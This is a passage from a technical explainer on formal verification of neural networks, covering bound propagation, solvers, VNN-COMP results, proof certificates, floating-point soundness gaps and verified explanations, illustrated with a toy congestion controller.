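- If it is inactive, then y = 2(x₁ − x₂), which is never below 0 in P.
- If it is active, then y = 2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1. The lowest value in P is 0.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.

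Neither case allows a negative y, which proves the property. The bound is now exact, because y is 0 at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5.

On the larger region, with x₁ from 0 to 1, both units are unstable, but one split is still enough. If the second unit is inactive, y is twice the output of a ReLU, so it cannot be negative. If it is active, the relaxation with a = 1 gives x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, which drops to −0.5 at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.5. But that point is outside this case, because the second unit is active only where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.

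The β-CROWN method makes use of such conditions. It subtracts β(x₁ + x₂ − 1) from the bound, where β is zero or positive. Wherever the condition holds, this can only lower the formula, so the bound remains valid. With β = 1 the formula becomes 2 − 4x₂, which is never below 0 in the region. β-CROWN therefore benefits from the condition while still doing only a cheap calculation over a rectangle. (A slope of a = 0.5 would also have worked here. In larger networks, the verifier adjusts the slopes and the multipliers together.)

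Splitting on units makes a verifier complete for ReLU networks, because after enough splits every unit has a fixed state and a linear program can find the exact minimum. Smooth activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent in the original Aurora, have no finite set of states. Tools can still bound them and split their ranges, but it no longer follows that they will eventually reach an answer.

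A verifier can also cut the input region into smaller boxes. This works well for a network with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five, but halving each of the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Even with two inputs, the process may never finish. In the toy example, y is 0 at the corner x₁ = x₂ = 0.5. For a box of width δ at that corner, linear relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.5δ, which approaches zero with each cut but never reaches it. If the requirement were y ≥ −0.01, halving each input five times would be enough. An engineer who is free to choose the threshold should therefore leave some margin.

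The number of unstable units can matter more than the size of the network. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites networks so that they compute the same function with fewer stable units. A unit that is always active and outputs z could become ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t, which always equals z but has two units that change state at z = t. On a benchmark that mixes original and rewritten networks, Kaulen and colleagues report that the strongest verifier settled 78% of the queries, while another that had solved every ACAS Xu query settled only 11%.

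### Mixed-integer programming and SMT solving

Some verifiers translate the query into a form that a general-purpose solver can handle. In mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method that industry uses for tasks such as scheduling, some of the variables must be whole numbers. The verifier gives each unstable unit a variable d, which is 0 if the unit is inactive and 1 if it is active, and adds four conditions:

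h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l(1 − d).

Setting d = 0 forces h to be 0, and setting d = 1 forces h to equal z. The solver looks for the lowest y that satisfies all the conditions. It usually begins by allowing d to be a fraction. In the toy example, this gives a lower bound of −0.25 on y, at d = 0.5, which is the same bound as linear relaxation gives. The solver then tries d = 0 and d = 1 separately and finds a minimum of 0 in both cases.

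The closer l and u are to the unit's true range, the less branching the solver needs. The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods described so far, therefore computes tight ranges with α-CROWN before passing some of the smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver. Mixed-integer programming was also competitive on its own when the verification competition began. SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London, entered a mixed-integer verifier and one based on symbolic intervals, and both were among the best on several benchmarks.

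Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. Reluplex adapts the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to networks with ReLUs. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and at first leaves out the constraint that links them.

In the toy, Reluplex would add the condition y < 0 and might start from x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, with unit outputs h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.2, so that y = −0.2. This satisfies every linear condition, but h₂ is wrong, because the second unit's input is 0. Two repairs are possible:

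- Changing h₂ to 0 makes y = 0, which breaks the condition y < 0.
- Raising the unit's input to 0.2 means moving x₁ to 0.7. The first unit's input then becomes 0.2 as well, so h₁ must be 0.2, and y rises to 0.2.

When repairs to a unit keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. Here both cases contradict y < 0, which proves the property. Splitting only on such units is an advantage in a large network, where many units never need to be split.

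Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. A newer tool, NeuralSAT, combines bounds on the network with conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When a branch fails, NeuralSAT records a combination of unit states that made it fail and rules out that combination in the rest of the search.

### The annual competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. The first competition had no ranking. The organisers now run all the tools themselves, on rented machines of equal cost. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores nothing. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right. For each benchmark,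 the organisers scale the points so that the best tool gets 100.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2026 results, which were presented in Lisbon in July. The main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 and from 7 ranked tools to 13. The table shows each tool's share of the maximum main-track score. For 2025, it uses the stricter of two scoring rules.

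| Tool | Main approach | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear relaxation with branch and bound | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| Vibecheck | a mixture, including linear relaxation and branch and bound | – | 94.9% |
| PyRAT | zonotopes with branch and bound | 76.8% | 75.6% |
| NeuralSAT | clause learning with bounds | 89.4% | 71.9% |
| NNV | star sets | 49.8% | 47.9% |
| CORA | zonotopes with splitting | 61.7% | 44.0% |
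| nnenum | star sets | 46.3% | 20.4% |
| SobolBox | sampling and optimisation | 37.1% | 18.8% |

Zonotopes and star sets are geometric shapes that enclose all the values a layer can produce. Like linear relaxation, they keep track of inputs that units share.

In both years, the leading tools combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Bound propagation consists mostly of large matrix calculations, so a graphics processor can work on many subproblems in parallel. Vibecheck took second place. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, write it over two months. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers on the main track, while the winner gave one.

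Software bugs and rounding errors can cause a method that is sound in theory to give wrong answers, and eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. SobolBox is unsound by design because it samples the network, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if all the outputs it finds satisfy the requirement. In 2025 it gave a wrong answer on 33 of the 100 logic puzzles, which have few counterexamples that are hard to find by sampling.

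The benchmark closest to networked systems is nn4sys. In 2025 it had twelve networks: two that predict where a record sits in a database, four that estimate how many records a query will match, and six that choose video bitrates, as Pensieve does. Its properties limit the prediction error or require monotonicity, meaning a larger input must give a larger output. All 194 properties were true.

| Tool | nn4sys properties reported as true, out of 194 |
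|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 194 |
| NeuralSAT | 120 |
| SobolBox | 107 |
| PyRAT | 40 |
| nnenum | 22 |
| NNV | 17 |

SobolBox was right all 107 times, but none of its answers is a proof. Among the sound methods, the gap between first and second place is far wider than in the overall ranking. This gap may overstate α,β-CROWN's advantage, because its developers proposed the benchmark with researchers at Northeastern University. They also simplified some of the systems for the competition. For example, they replaced the original database index's tree of small networks with one larger network. A perfect score therefore shows that the best tool can verify such properties, but an engineer with a different tool or an unmodified system may do much worse.

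### Which networks and properties are within reach

Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu benchmark, which has 186 queries. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025 and again in 2026, three tools settled all the queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, finding that 139 of the properties hold and 47 are false.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, as α,β-CROWN's results in 2025 show:

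| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| nn4sys | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 63 of 69 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

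VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN settled every query about it. Some of those queries change only a single pixel, which leaves most units stable. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but their queries let every pixel vary, and they contain operations more complicated than a ReLU. The transformer queries are also harder because the benchmark's designers removed those that were easy to prove or refute. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, the same tool settled 160 of 200 queries in 2026, though the images may have differed between the two years.

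Verifiers still often time out on image classifiers when every pixel can change. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six classifiers with methods meant to make them provably robust, then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries. It timed out on 5% of them, and on 14% for the worst network. Ladner and colleagues include 60 of these queries, weighted towards the hard ones, in the 2026 competition, where the best tool settled 38.

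Proofs take more work than counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that Kaulen entered for comparison, first searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, without branching. On ACAS Xu it found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs. The remaining proofs needed more than these simple bounds, and for them branching is worth the extra computation.

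Competition results also depend on tuning, because developers choose the settings for their own tools, often separately for each benchmark. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no tuning. With most other tools, an engineer with a new network will probably have to spend time tuning the settings or accept weaker results.

The benchmarks cover control properties as well as robustness and output limits. One set of queries tests whether a quadrotor controller is stable, and α,β-CROWN settled all 80 in 2025. Those proofs use a small network to approximate the quadrotor's physics, so their reliability depends on how accurate that approximation is. Another set tests whether safety conditions for nine control tasks hold throughout a bounded range of states. The systems have two to six state variables, and three tools settled all twelve queries in 2026.

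Properties that compare two runs of a network, such as monotonicity, are newer to the competition. The old file format could not express them directly, so benchmark designers had to build the comparison into the network itself. A format introduced in 2026 lets a property refer to several inputs and several networks. Six tools were ranked on the track that includes benchmarks available only in this format, compared with thirteen on the main track.

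Aurora, Pensieve and CMARS are no larger than many networks that verifiers handle easily. Whether a proof succeeds will depend less on their size than on how wide a region the engineer specifies, how many units are unstable in that region, and whether the property compares several runs.

### When the guarantee is only probable

For networks too large for exact proof, some tools offer a probabilistic guarantee. NNV and its successor n2v can use conformal prediction, which converts random samples into a bound with a stated error rate. For example, an engineer might draw 999 inputs at random from P, run the network on each, and record the lowest y. If another input is drawn the same way, each of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely to give the lowest y, so the chance that the new input's y falls below the recorded minimum is at most 1 in 1,000. The method needs no access to the weights, and the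 number of runs does not depend on the size of the network.

The conformal guarantee allows for rare exceptions, so it can be correct even when the property is false. For example, if x₂ in the toy query can go up to 0.51 instead of 0.5, the property y ≥ 0 becomes false, because y is −0.02 at x₁ = x₂ = 0.51. But the violations fill only about 0.06% of the region, so the engineer's 999 random inputs will miss all of them more than half the time. A complete verifier would return a counterexample.

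Rare exceptions matter more when the controller acts often. CMARS makes a decision every 50 milliseconds, so a violation with a probability of 0.06% would occur about every minute and a half. The guarantee also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the samples. Changing network conditions can break that assumption, and an attacker can break it deliberately by choosing one of the exceptions. An exact proof covers every input in P, however rarely it occurs.

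The difference can be hard to see in published results, because a tool may report both kinds of answer as "verified". In 2025, NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties as true and won that benchmark under the strict scoring rule. But α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29 of the same 200 properties, so the two tools contradicted each other at least 19 times. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, they counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong, and its score for that benchmark fell to zero. Kaulen and colleagues do not say whether those answers came from conformal prediction or from one of NNV's exact methods.

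## Proof certificates that another program can check

Counterexamples from one of the tools exposed the contradiction between NNV and α,β-CROWN, and anyone can test a counterexample by running the network. When a tool reports that no counterexample exists, an engineer has nothing to run and can rely on the answer only by trusting a large program, any outside solvers it calls, and the rounding in a very long calculation.

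A proof certificate makes much of this trust unnecessary. It records the verifier's reasoning so that a separate, simpler program can check it. A false step should make the check fail, however complicated the verifier is.

Certificates can be far longer than counterexamples. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that if every true property had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

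### Errors that comparing tools cannot catch

The usual way to find a wrong answer is to compare verifiers. *DelBugV* (2023), a method for tracing bugs, starts from a query on which two verifiers disagree. One of them must have given a counterexample. If running the network on it confirms the violation, the other verifier is faulty. Otherwise, the one that gave the counterexample is faulty.

Comparing the results of different verifiers does not expose an unsound result when no tool can find a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported that every property in a benchmark of vision transformers was true, and no other entrant could refute any of them. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

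Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, describe that case and offer a test for such bugs. They trained 26 networks to give wrong labels at certain chosen inputs and correct labels wherever a standard attack would search. They kept each planted error small, because attacks find large errors more easily, and discarded any that a stronger attack could find. The remaining 206 counterexamples exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

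Zhou and colleagues included ordinary queries so that developers could not assume that every property was false. The version in the 2025 competition lacks this safeguard. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every property in it has a counterexample, so a tool could avoid mistakes by never answering "true". Even with the safeguard, a verifier that made no mistakes on the test could still get its next answer wrong, but a certificate lets the engineer check that answer.

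### Adding equations until they contradict each other

Isac and colleagues added certificates to Marabou. Like Reluplex, Marabou splits a unit into its active and inactive cases when it has to, so its search forms a tree. Each end point, or leaf, is a set of linear constraints with no solution. The certificate copies this tree and stores a short list of numbers at each leaf, called a Farkas vector, which proves that the leaf's constraints have no solution.

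Suppose the variables at a leaf form a list V, with equations A·V = 0 and a lower and upper bound for each variable. The checker multiplies each equation by the matching number in the Farkas vector and adds the results. This gives a single equation,

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … = 0.

The checker computes the largest value the left side can take by using the upper bound of every variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of every variable with a negative coefficient. If this value is below zero, the equation cannot hold, so the leaf contains no counterexample.

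Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that whenever the constraints have no solution, some set of multipliers combines them into a contradiction. Marabou does not need a separate search for these multipliers because its simplex method already works by adding multiples of equations. Isac and colleagues modified Marabou to record those multiples.

### A certificate for the toy controller

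In the toy congestion controller, let x₁ lie between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.5, and ask whether y can be −0.1 or lower. Call the inputs of the two units z₁ and z₂ and their outputs h₁ and h₂. Two extra variables, a₁ and a₂, measure how far each output exceeds its input. They are never negative, because a ReLU never returns less than it receives. The constant 1 in the formula becomes a variable c whose bounds are both 1. The equations are:

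1. x₁ − x₂ − z₁ = 0
2. x₁ + x₂ − c − z₂ = 0
3. 2h₁ − h₂ − y = 0
4. h₁ − z₁ − a₁ = 0
5. h₂ − z₂ − a₂ = 0

These equations and bounds alone still allow the false starting point from the Reluplex example, where y = −0.2, so the verifier splits on the second unit.

If the second unit is inactive, h₂ is 0. The Farkas vector (0, 0, −1, 0, 0) reverses the signs in equation 3 and ignores the others, which gives

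−2h₁ + h₂ + y = 0.

The largest possible value of the left side is −2 × 0 + 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, so the equation cannot hold.

If the second unit is active, a₂ is 0. The Farkas vector (−2, 1, −1, 2, −1) cancels the units' inputs and outputs and leaves

y − x₁ + 3x₂ − c − 2a₁ + a₂ = 0.

The largest possible value is −0.1 − 0.5 + 1.5 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −0.1, which is again a contradiction. The equation is another form of the active-case formula from the branch-and-bound proof, y = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1.

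The certificate consists of one split and two lists of five numbers. A checker confirms that the tree starts from the right query, that the two branches are the two states of the same unit, and that each list produces a contradiction. It doesn't need to search or divide, and avoiding division makes its arithmetic more stable.

The same two lists work for any negative threshold. If the query were y ≤ −0.001, both totals would be −0.001. Together these certificates show that y is never negative. But a threshold this close to zero leaves little margin, so on a real network rounding errors in the checker could determine whether it accepts the certificate.

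### Lemmas for tighter bounds

Verifiers also tighten variable bounds, because a tighter bound can make a split unnecessary. In the toy example, equation 1 shows that z₁ is at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A long run can include many thousands of such steps, and most do not contribute to the final contradiction. Isac and colleagues therefore store only two vectors per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Each vector records how to derive the bound directly from the bounds in the query and the splits, so the storage does not grow with the number of steps.

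Some bounds follow from the ReLU itself, and no sum of equations can produce them. For example, z₁ is never negative, so the first unit is always active and a₁ must be 0. The certificate records this bound as a lemma, which consists of the vector that proves z₁ ≥ 0 and the name of a rule from a fixed list. Marabou has eight such rules for ReLUs. Another is that if a unit's output is at most 5, so is its input.

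### The cost on ACAS Xu

Isac and colleagues tried the method on all 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou proved 113 of the 180 properties, and the certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per proved property. Recording the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average. Checking a certificate usually took much less time than finding the proof.

The checker rejected 77 leaves, about one in 19,000, and 97 of the 113 certificates had no rejected leaves. Isac and colleagues gave each rejected leaf to cvc5, a general SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic. It confirmed that none had a solution, taking under 20 seconds per leaf. Marabou's conclusions had been right, but rounding had probably made some of its multipliers inaccurate. cvc5 would have been far too slow for the complete queries, so it makes sense to use a fast verifier for most of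 the work and a precise solver for the few leaves that fail.

The 5.7% probably understates how much certificates slow verification. Isac and colleagues had so far adapted only some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds to work with certificates, and they switched off the others for the experiments. A user who wants certificates loses whatever speed those other methods would have added. Marabou also simplifies each query before it starts recording the proof, so the certificate does not cover that step.

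### Removing lemmas that the proof never uses

Marabou stores lemmas as soon as it finds them, so its certificates contain many useless ones. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that removes these by working backwards from each leaf. The combined equation at a leaf uses only one of each variable's two bounds. If a lemma supplied that bound, the method keeps the lemma and examines the lemma's own vector in the same way. It can then delete every lemma it has not reached. A second step looks for lemmas that can be derived from fewer of the earlier lemmas, which allows further deletions.

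The program would delete the toy lemma a₁ ≤ 0. At the active leaf, a₁ has the coefficient −2, so the contradiction uses its lower bound, but the lemma supplies an upper bound. At the inactive leaf, a₁ does not appear.

Across several benchmarks, the best version of the method made certificates 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. Deleting lemmas during the search can also reduce the memory the verifier needs. A bug in the deletion step could not make a false property look proved, because a certificate without a necessary lemma would fail the check.

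*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes another way to shorten certificates. The verifier would prove the property for a smaller, simplified network, then add a proof that this network covers everything the original can do. The paper describes the method as work in progress that should produce smaller proofs.

### Checking the checker

Isac and colleagues' checker is much simpler than Marabou, but it is still a C++ program that calculates with rounded numbers. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, an industrial programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Imandra calculates exactly, and programmers can use it to prove theorems about the same code they run.

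Desmartin and colleagues used Imandra to prove the part of Farkas' lemma that the checker relies on. They also proved that the two branches of a ReLU split cover every case and that all eight lemma rules are valid. They have not yet combined these results into one theorem stating that no counterexample exists whenever the checker accepts a complete tree.

On 90 true properties of a robot's navigation network, the exact Imandra checker took about 106 seconds per certificate on average, some 2,000 times as long as the C++ checker, which took about 0.05 seconds. Both accepted every certificate. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures chosen because they are easy to reason about, so a faster version may be possible. Until then, an engineer might use the C++ checker during development and the exact one only for the final version of a controller.

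### Certificates in exact fractions

Exact checking does not require a theorem prover. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes certificates made entirely of fractions. The constraints take the form A·v ≤ b, and the certificate is a list of multipliers λ. The checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, that λᵀA is exactly zero, and that λᵀb is negative. A valid certificate combines the constraints into a false statement such as 0 ≤ −1/10.

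For the active case of the toy query, three constraints are enough:

- 1 × (−x₁ ≤ −1/2)
- 3 × (x₂ ≤ 1/2)
- 1 × (x₁ − 3x₂ ≤ −11/10)

The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to −1/2 + 3/2 − 11/10 = −1/10. Gokavarapu proves that if constraints on d variables contradict each other, some set of at most d + 1 of them already does. The toy example has two inputs, so at most three constraints are needed. A similar certificate can prove a tightened bound, but then λᵀA must equal the coefficients of the new bound and λᵀb must not exceed its limit.

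A companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025), combines the certificates from all the leaves into a proof for the whole region. It also reuses them during the search. If a certificate shows that certain unit states cannot occur together, the verifier can skip every later branch that contains that combination.

Neither paper reports experiments, so it is unclear how large the fractions would grow on a network like Aurora. Requiring exact cancellation also creates work for a solver that calculates with rounded numbers, because it has to convert its multipliers into fractions that cancel perfectly. In Marabou's format, by contrast, every variable has bounds, so a small leftover term shifts the total only slightly.

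### The deployed network computes something slightly different

Even a perfect certificate usually applies to a formula over real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits. The order in which numbers are added can therefore change the result. With double precision and rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 equals 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input.

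*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to show that two verifiers were unsound in practice. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a verifier can correctly bound a network's real-number output and still miss the output of the deployed network. More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because the verifier analyses a different function from the one the deployed network computes.

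An attacker can exploit this difference deliberately, as a small change to the toy controller shows:

y′ = y − 3 × (1 − (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴)).

In real arithmetic the outer bracket is zero, so y′ equals y and every certificate for y remains valid. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so the inner bracket becomes 0 and y′ = y − 3. Since y is never more than 2, the controller then always cuts the rate, though it behaves normally in double precision. Szász and colleagues built classifiers with hidden switches of this kind, triggered by the precision or order of the calculations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them.

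Such a backdoor requires someone who can choose the weights and knows enough about the hardware the network will run on, so an engineer should be more careful with a network that someone else trained. Accidental errors are much smaller. In the original toy controller they are around one ten-millionth, so a margin of 0.1 covers them easily. But they grow in larger networks, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that they are large enough to invalidate many published safety proofs. This is another reason to leave a margin when choosing a threshold.

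Other remedies can narrow the gap at its source. Interval bounds cover the deployed output if the verifier knows the number format and the order of additions that gives the most extreme result. Fixed-point arithmetic is another option, since its rounding error has a known limit. A few researchers write the network as a C program and verify that, because ONNX, the standard format for exchanging networks, omits the necessary details. These remedies seem more practical for a controller like Aurora than for a large image classifier, because a small network can run on one processor core in a fixed order.

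### TorchLean

Conversion errors, like rounding, can make the verified network differ from the deployed one. Engineers typically train a network in PyTorch, export it to ONNX, and give the exported file to a verifier. A mistake in the conversion, such as adding a layer's constants along the wrong axis, can produce a network that runs without errors but computes a different function. A valid certificate for that network may not prove anything about the deployed one.

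George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *TORCHLEAN* by defining the network once, inside the proof assistant Lean 4, which checks every proof with a small trusted core called the kernel. TorchLean turns a network into a graph of basic operations, each with a precise mathematical meaning, and uses the same graph to train, run and verify the network. The graph can work with real numbers, intervals, linear bounds, or single-precision numbers that Lean models bit by bit.

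The intended guarantee is that if the checker accepts a certificate for a graph and a property, the property holds for the function that the graph defines. An outside tool such as α,β-CROWN can do the difficult computation and export its bounds, slopes and unit states. Lean then recomputes each step and accepts the certificate only if its results match those in the certificate.

George and colleagues tested this approach on 30 queries about small classifiers of handwritten digits:

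| Method | Properties proved, out of 30 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds in Lean | 0 | 6 seconds |
| CROWN bounds in Lean | 6 | 23 seconds |
| CROWN bounds with adjusted slopes in Lean | 6 | 14 seconds |
| α-CROWN outside Lean | 13 | 8 seconds |

The outside program proved about twice as many properties, but its results do not count as TorchLean proofs until Lean has replayed them. The Lean results are also weaker than they may seem because, for speed, the checks used the computer's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's kernel cannot verify.

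The bit-by-bit model avoids this problem for basic arithmetic but is extremely slow. In one experiment, a short search for violations of a neural controller's safety conditions took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times as long. Someone must still establish that the real processor behaves like the model. George and colleagues treat this as a separate assumption, as they do for code that runs on graphics processors.

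### What each design leaves to trust

None of these designs can tell an engineer whether the property was the right one to prove. They also differ in how much software and hardware the engineer has to take on trust:

| Design | What the check covers | What the engineer must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou with the C++ checker | every split, lemma and leaf | the checker's code and rounding; the translation and simplification of the query; the deployed arithmetic |
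| Marabou with the Imandra checker | the same, in exact arithmetic | Imandra itself; the missing theorem about complete trees; the translation and simplification of the query; the deployed arithmetic |
| Exact fractions | every contradiction and tightened bound, in exact arithmetic | a short checking program; the translation of the network into constraints; the deployed arithmetic |
| TorchLean | bounds and certificates for the graph defined in Lean | Lean's kernel; ordinary floating point where the check uses it; the conversion of imported networks; the match between the graph and the real hardware |

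## Explanations that come with a proof

A surrogate model that agrees with a controller on known inputs may disagree on new ones, but a verifier can prove that an explanation holds for every input in a region. A sufficient explanation, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of input features that determines the decision. If those features keep their current values, the decision stays the same however the other features vary within a stated range.

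Formally, let v be the present input, and give each feature i a range Rᵢ that contains its value vᵢ. A set S of features is sufficient if the decision is the same as at v for every input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in S and xⱼ in Rⱼ for every other feature j. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) uses ranges that cover every value a feature can take. Work on images more often lets each pixel move only a small distance, called the radius, from its present value. In both cases, sufficiency is a property that a verifier can check, so testing one set takes one query.

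Take the toy congestion controller at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2, where y = 1.3. Let the decision be "do not cut the rate", which means y ≥ 0, and let both inputs range over [0, 1]. If latency growth stays at 0.2, the share of acknowledged packets gives three cases:

- For x₁ up to 0.2, both units are inactive and y = 0.
- For x₁ between 0.2 and 0.8, only the first unit is active and y = 2(x₁ − 0.2).
- For x₁ above 0.8, both units are active and y = x₁ + 0.4.

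These are never negative, so latency growth alone is a sufficient explanation. The acknowledged share alone is not sufficient, because at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 1 the controller gives y = −0.9 and cuts the rate.

The explanation exposes a fault in the controller, which at this latency holds its rate even when no packet is acknowledged. y is also 0 when one packet in ten gets through. That can certainly happen, although an input with no acknowledgements might not, since the sender would have no delays to measure. LIME's weights at this point, 1 and −3, did not reveal the problem because they describe only the immediate neighbourhood.

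The explanation depends on how the engineer words the decision. If the decision is "raise the rate", which means y > 0, latency growth alone is no longer enough, because y falls to 0 when few packets get through, so the explanation must include both features.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The basic algorithm starts with an explanation that includes every feature, which is always sufficient but useless. For each feature in turn, it uses the verifier to check whether the decision could change if that feature varied along with those already dropped. If the verifier proves that it could not, the algorithm drops the feature from the explanation. Otherwise the feature stays. A network with n inputs needs n queries.

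*VeriX* (2022), which applied this algorithm to image classifiers, notes that a sound verifier is enough to guarantee that the explanation is sufficient. If the verifier is also complete, no feature in the explanation is redundant. With an incomplete verifier, the algorithm may keep a feature it could have freed, so the explanation can be longer than necessary but is still correct.

An explanation with no redundant feature is called subset-minimal, but a smaller explanation may exist. Suppose a controller holds its rate if loss is low, or if latency and jitter are both low, and all three are currently low. Latency and jitter together form a subset-minimal explanation, since neither is enough alone, but loss by itself is a smaller one. The algorithm returns latency and jitter if it tries removing loss first.

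The toy controller shows how much the order and the range matter. Starting again from (0.9, 0.2), let each input move by at most a given radius without leaving [0, 1]:

| Radius | Subset-minimal explanations for "do not cut the rate" |
|---|---|
| up to 0.325 | no features at all |
| above 0.325, up to about 0.433 | the acknowledged share alone, or latency growth alone |
| above about 0.433 | latency growth alone |

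For small radii, no allowed change can make the controller cut its rate, so the explanation is empty. At a radius of 0.4, either input can vary alone without changing the decision, but if both vary, they can reach x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.6, where y = −0.1 and the decision changes. The algorithm frees whichever input it tries first and keeps the other in the explanation.

Finding the smallest explanation is much harder than finding a subset-minimal one. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for general networks. Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems that involve deciding whether some choice works against every response. Here the choice is a set of features, and the responses are all the values the other features could take. Checking even one set takes a verification query, and in the worst case the number of queries grows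 exponentially with the number of features.

Networking controllers have few features, though. The version of Aurora with 9 inputs has only 512 sets of features, so an engineer could test them all. CMARS, with 19 inputs, has about 520,000 sets, and Pensieve, with 25, has about 34 million. Many of these sets would not need a query, because any set that contains a sufficient explanation is also sufficient. The one-at-a-time algorithm would need only one query per feature, which is 9, 19 or 25 queries for these controllers.

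### Cheaper explanations for images

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on images, where even one query per pixel takes a lot of computing time. The usual datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits of 784 pixels), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and GTSRB (German road signs). In one comparison, VeriX took about 700 seconds on average to explain the label of an MNIST digit, and the explanation contained 472 pixels.

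Its successor VeriX+, described in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), improves the order in which the algorithm tries the pixels and tests them in batches. If the verifier proves that a whole batch can vary together, the algorithm frees all of it with one query; otherwise it splits the batch in half. VeriX+ made explanations 38% smaller on GTSRB and cut the time by 90% on MNIST.

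Another way to save time is to make the network smaller. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) merges units that behave alike over the input region. For each class, the merged network outputs a range that is guaranteed to contain the original network's output. A set of features that is sufficient for the merged network is therefore sufficient for the original. The reverse does not hold, so when a query fails, the method checks whether the counterexample also works on the original network. If it does, the feature stays in the explanation. Otherwise, the method splits some of the merged units and tries again.

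The network in their worked example has three inputs and three hidden units, and fixing the third input is enough to guarantee class 2. With all three hidden units merged, the score for class 2 ranges from 17 to 59 and the score for class 1 from 4 to 28. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails. With only two units merged, class 2 ranges from 37 to 55 and class 1 from 8 to 22, so the proof succeeds on a network still smaller than the original.

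Given enough time, this method reaches the same explanation as the basic algorithm. The table compares the two methods when both use the same verifier. The sizes are averages at a time limit of 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB.

| Images | Time, basic algorithm | Time, with merging | Pixels left at the limit, basic | Pixels left at the limit, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
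| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
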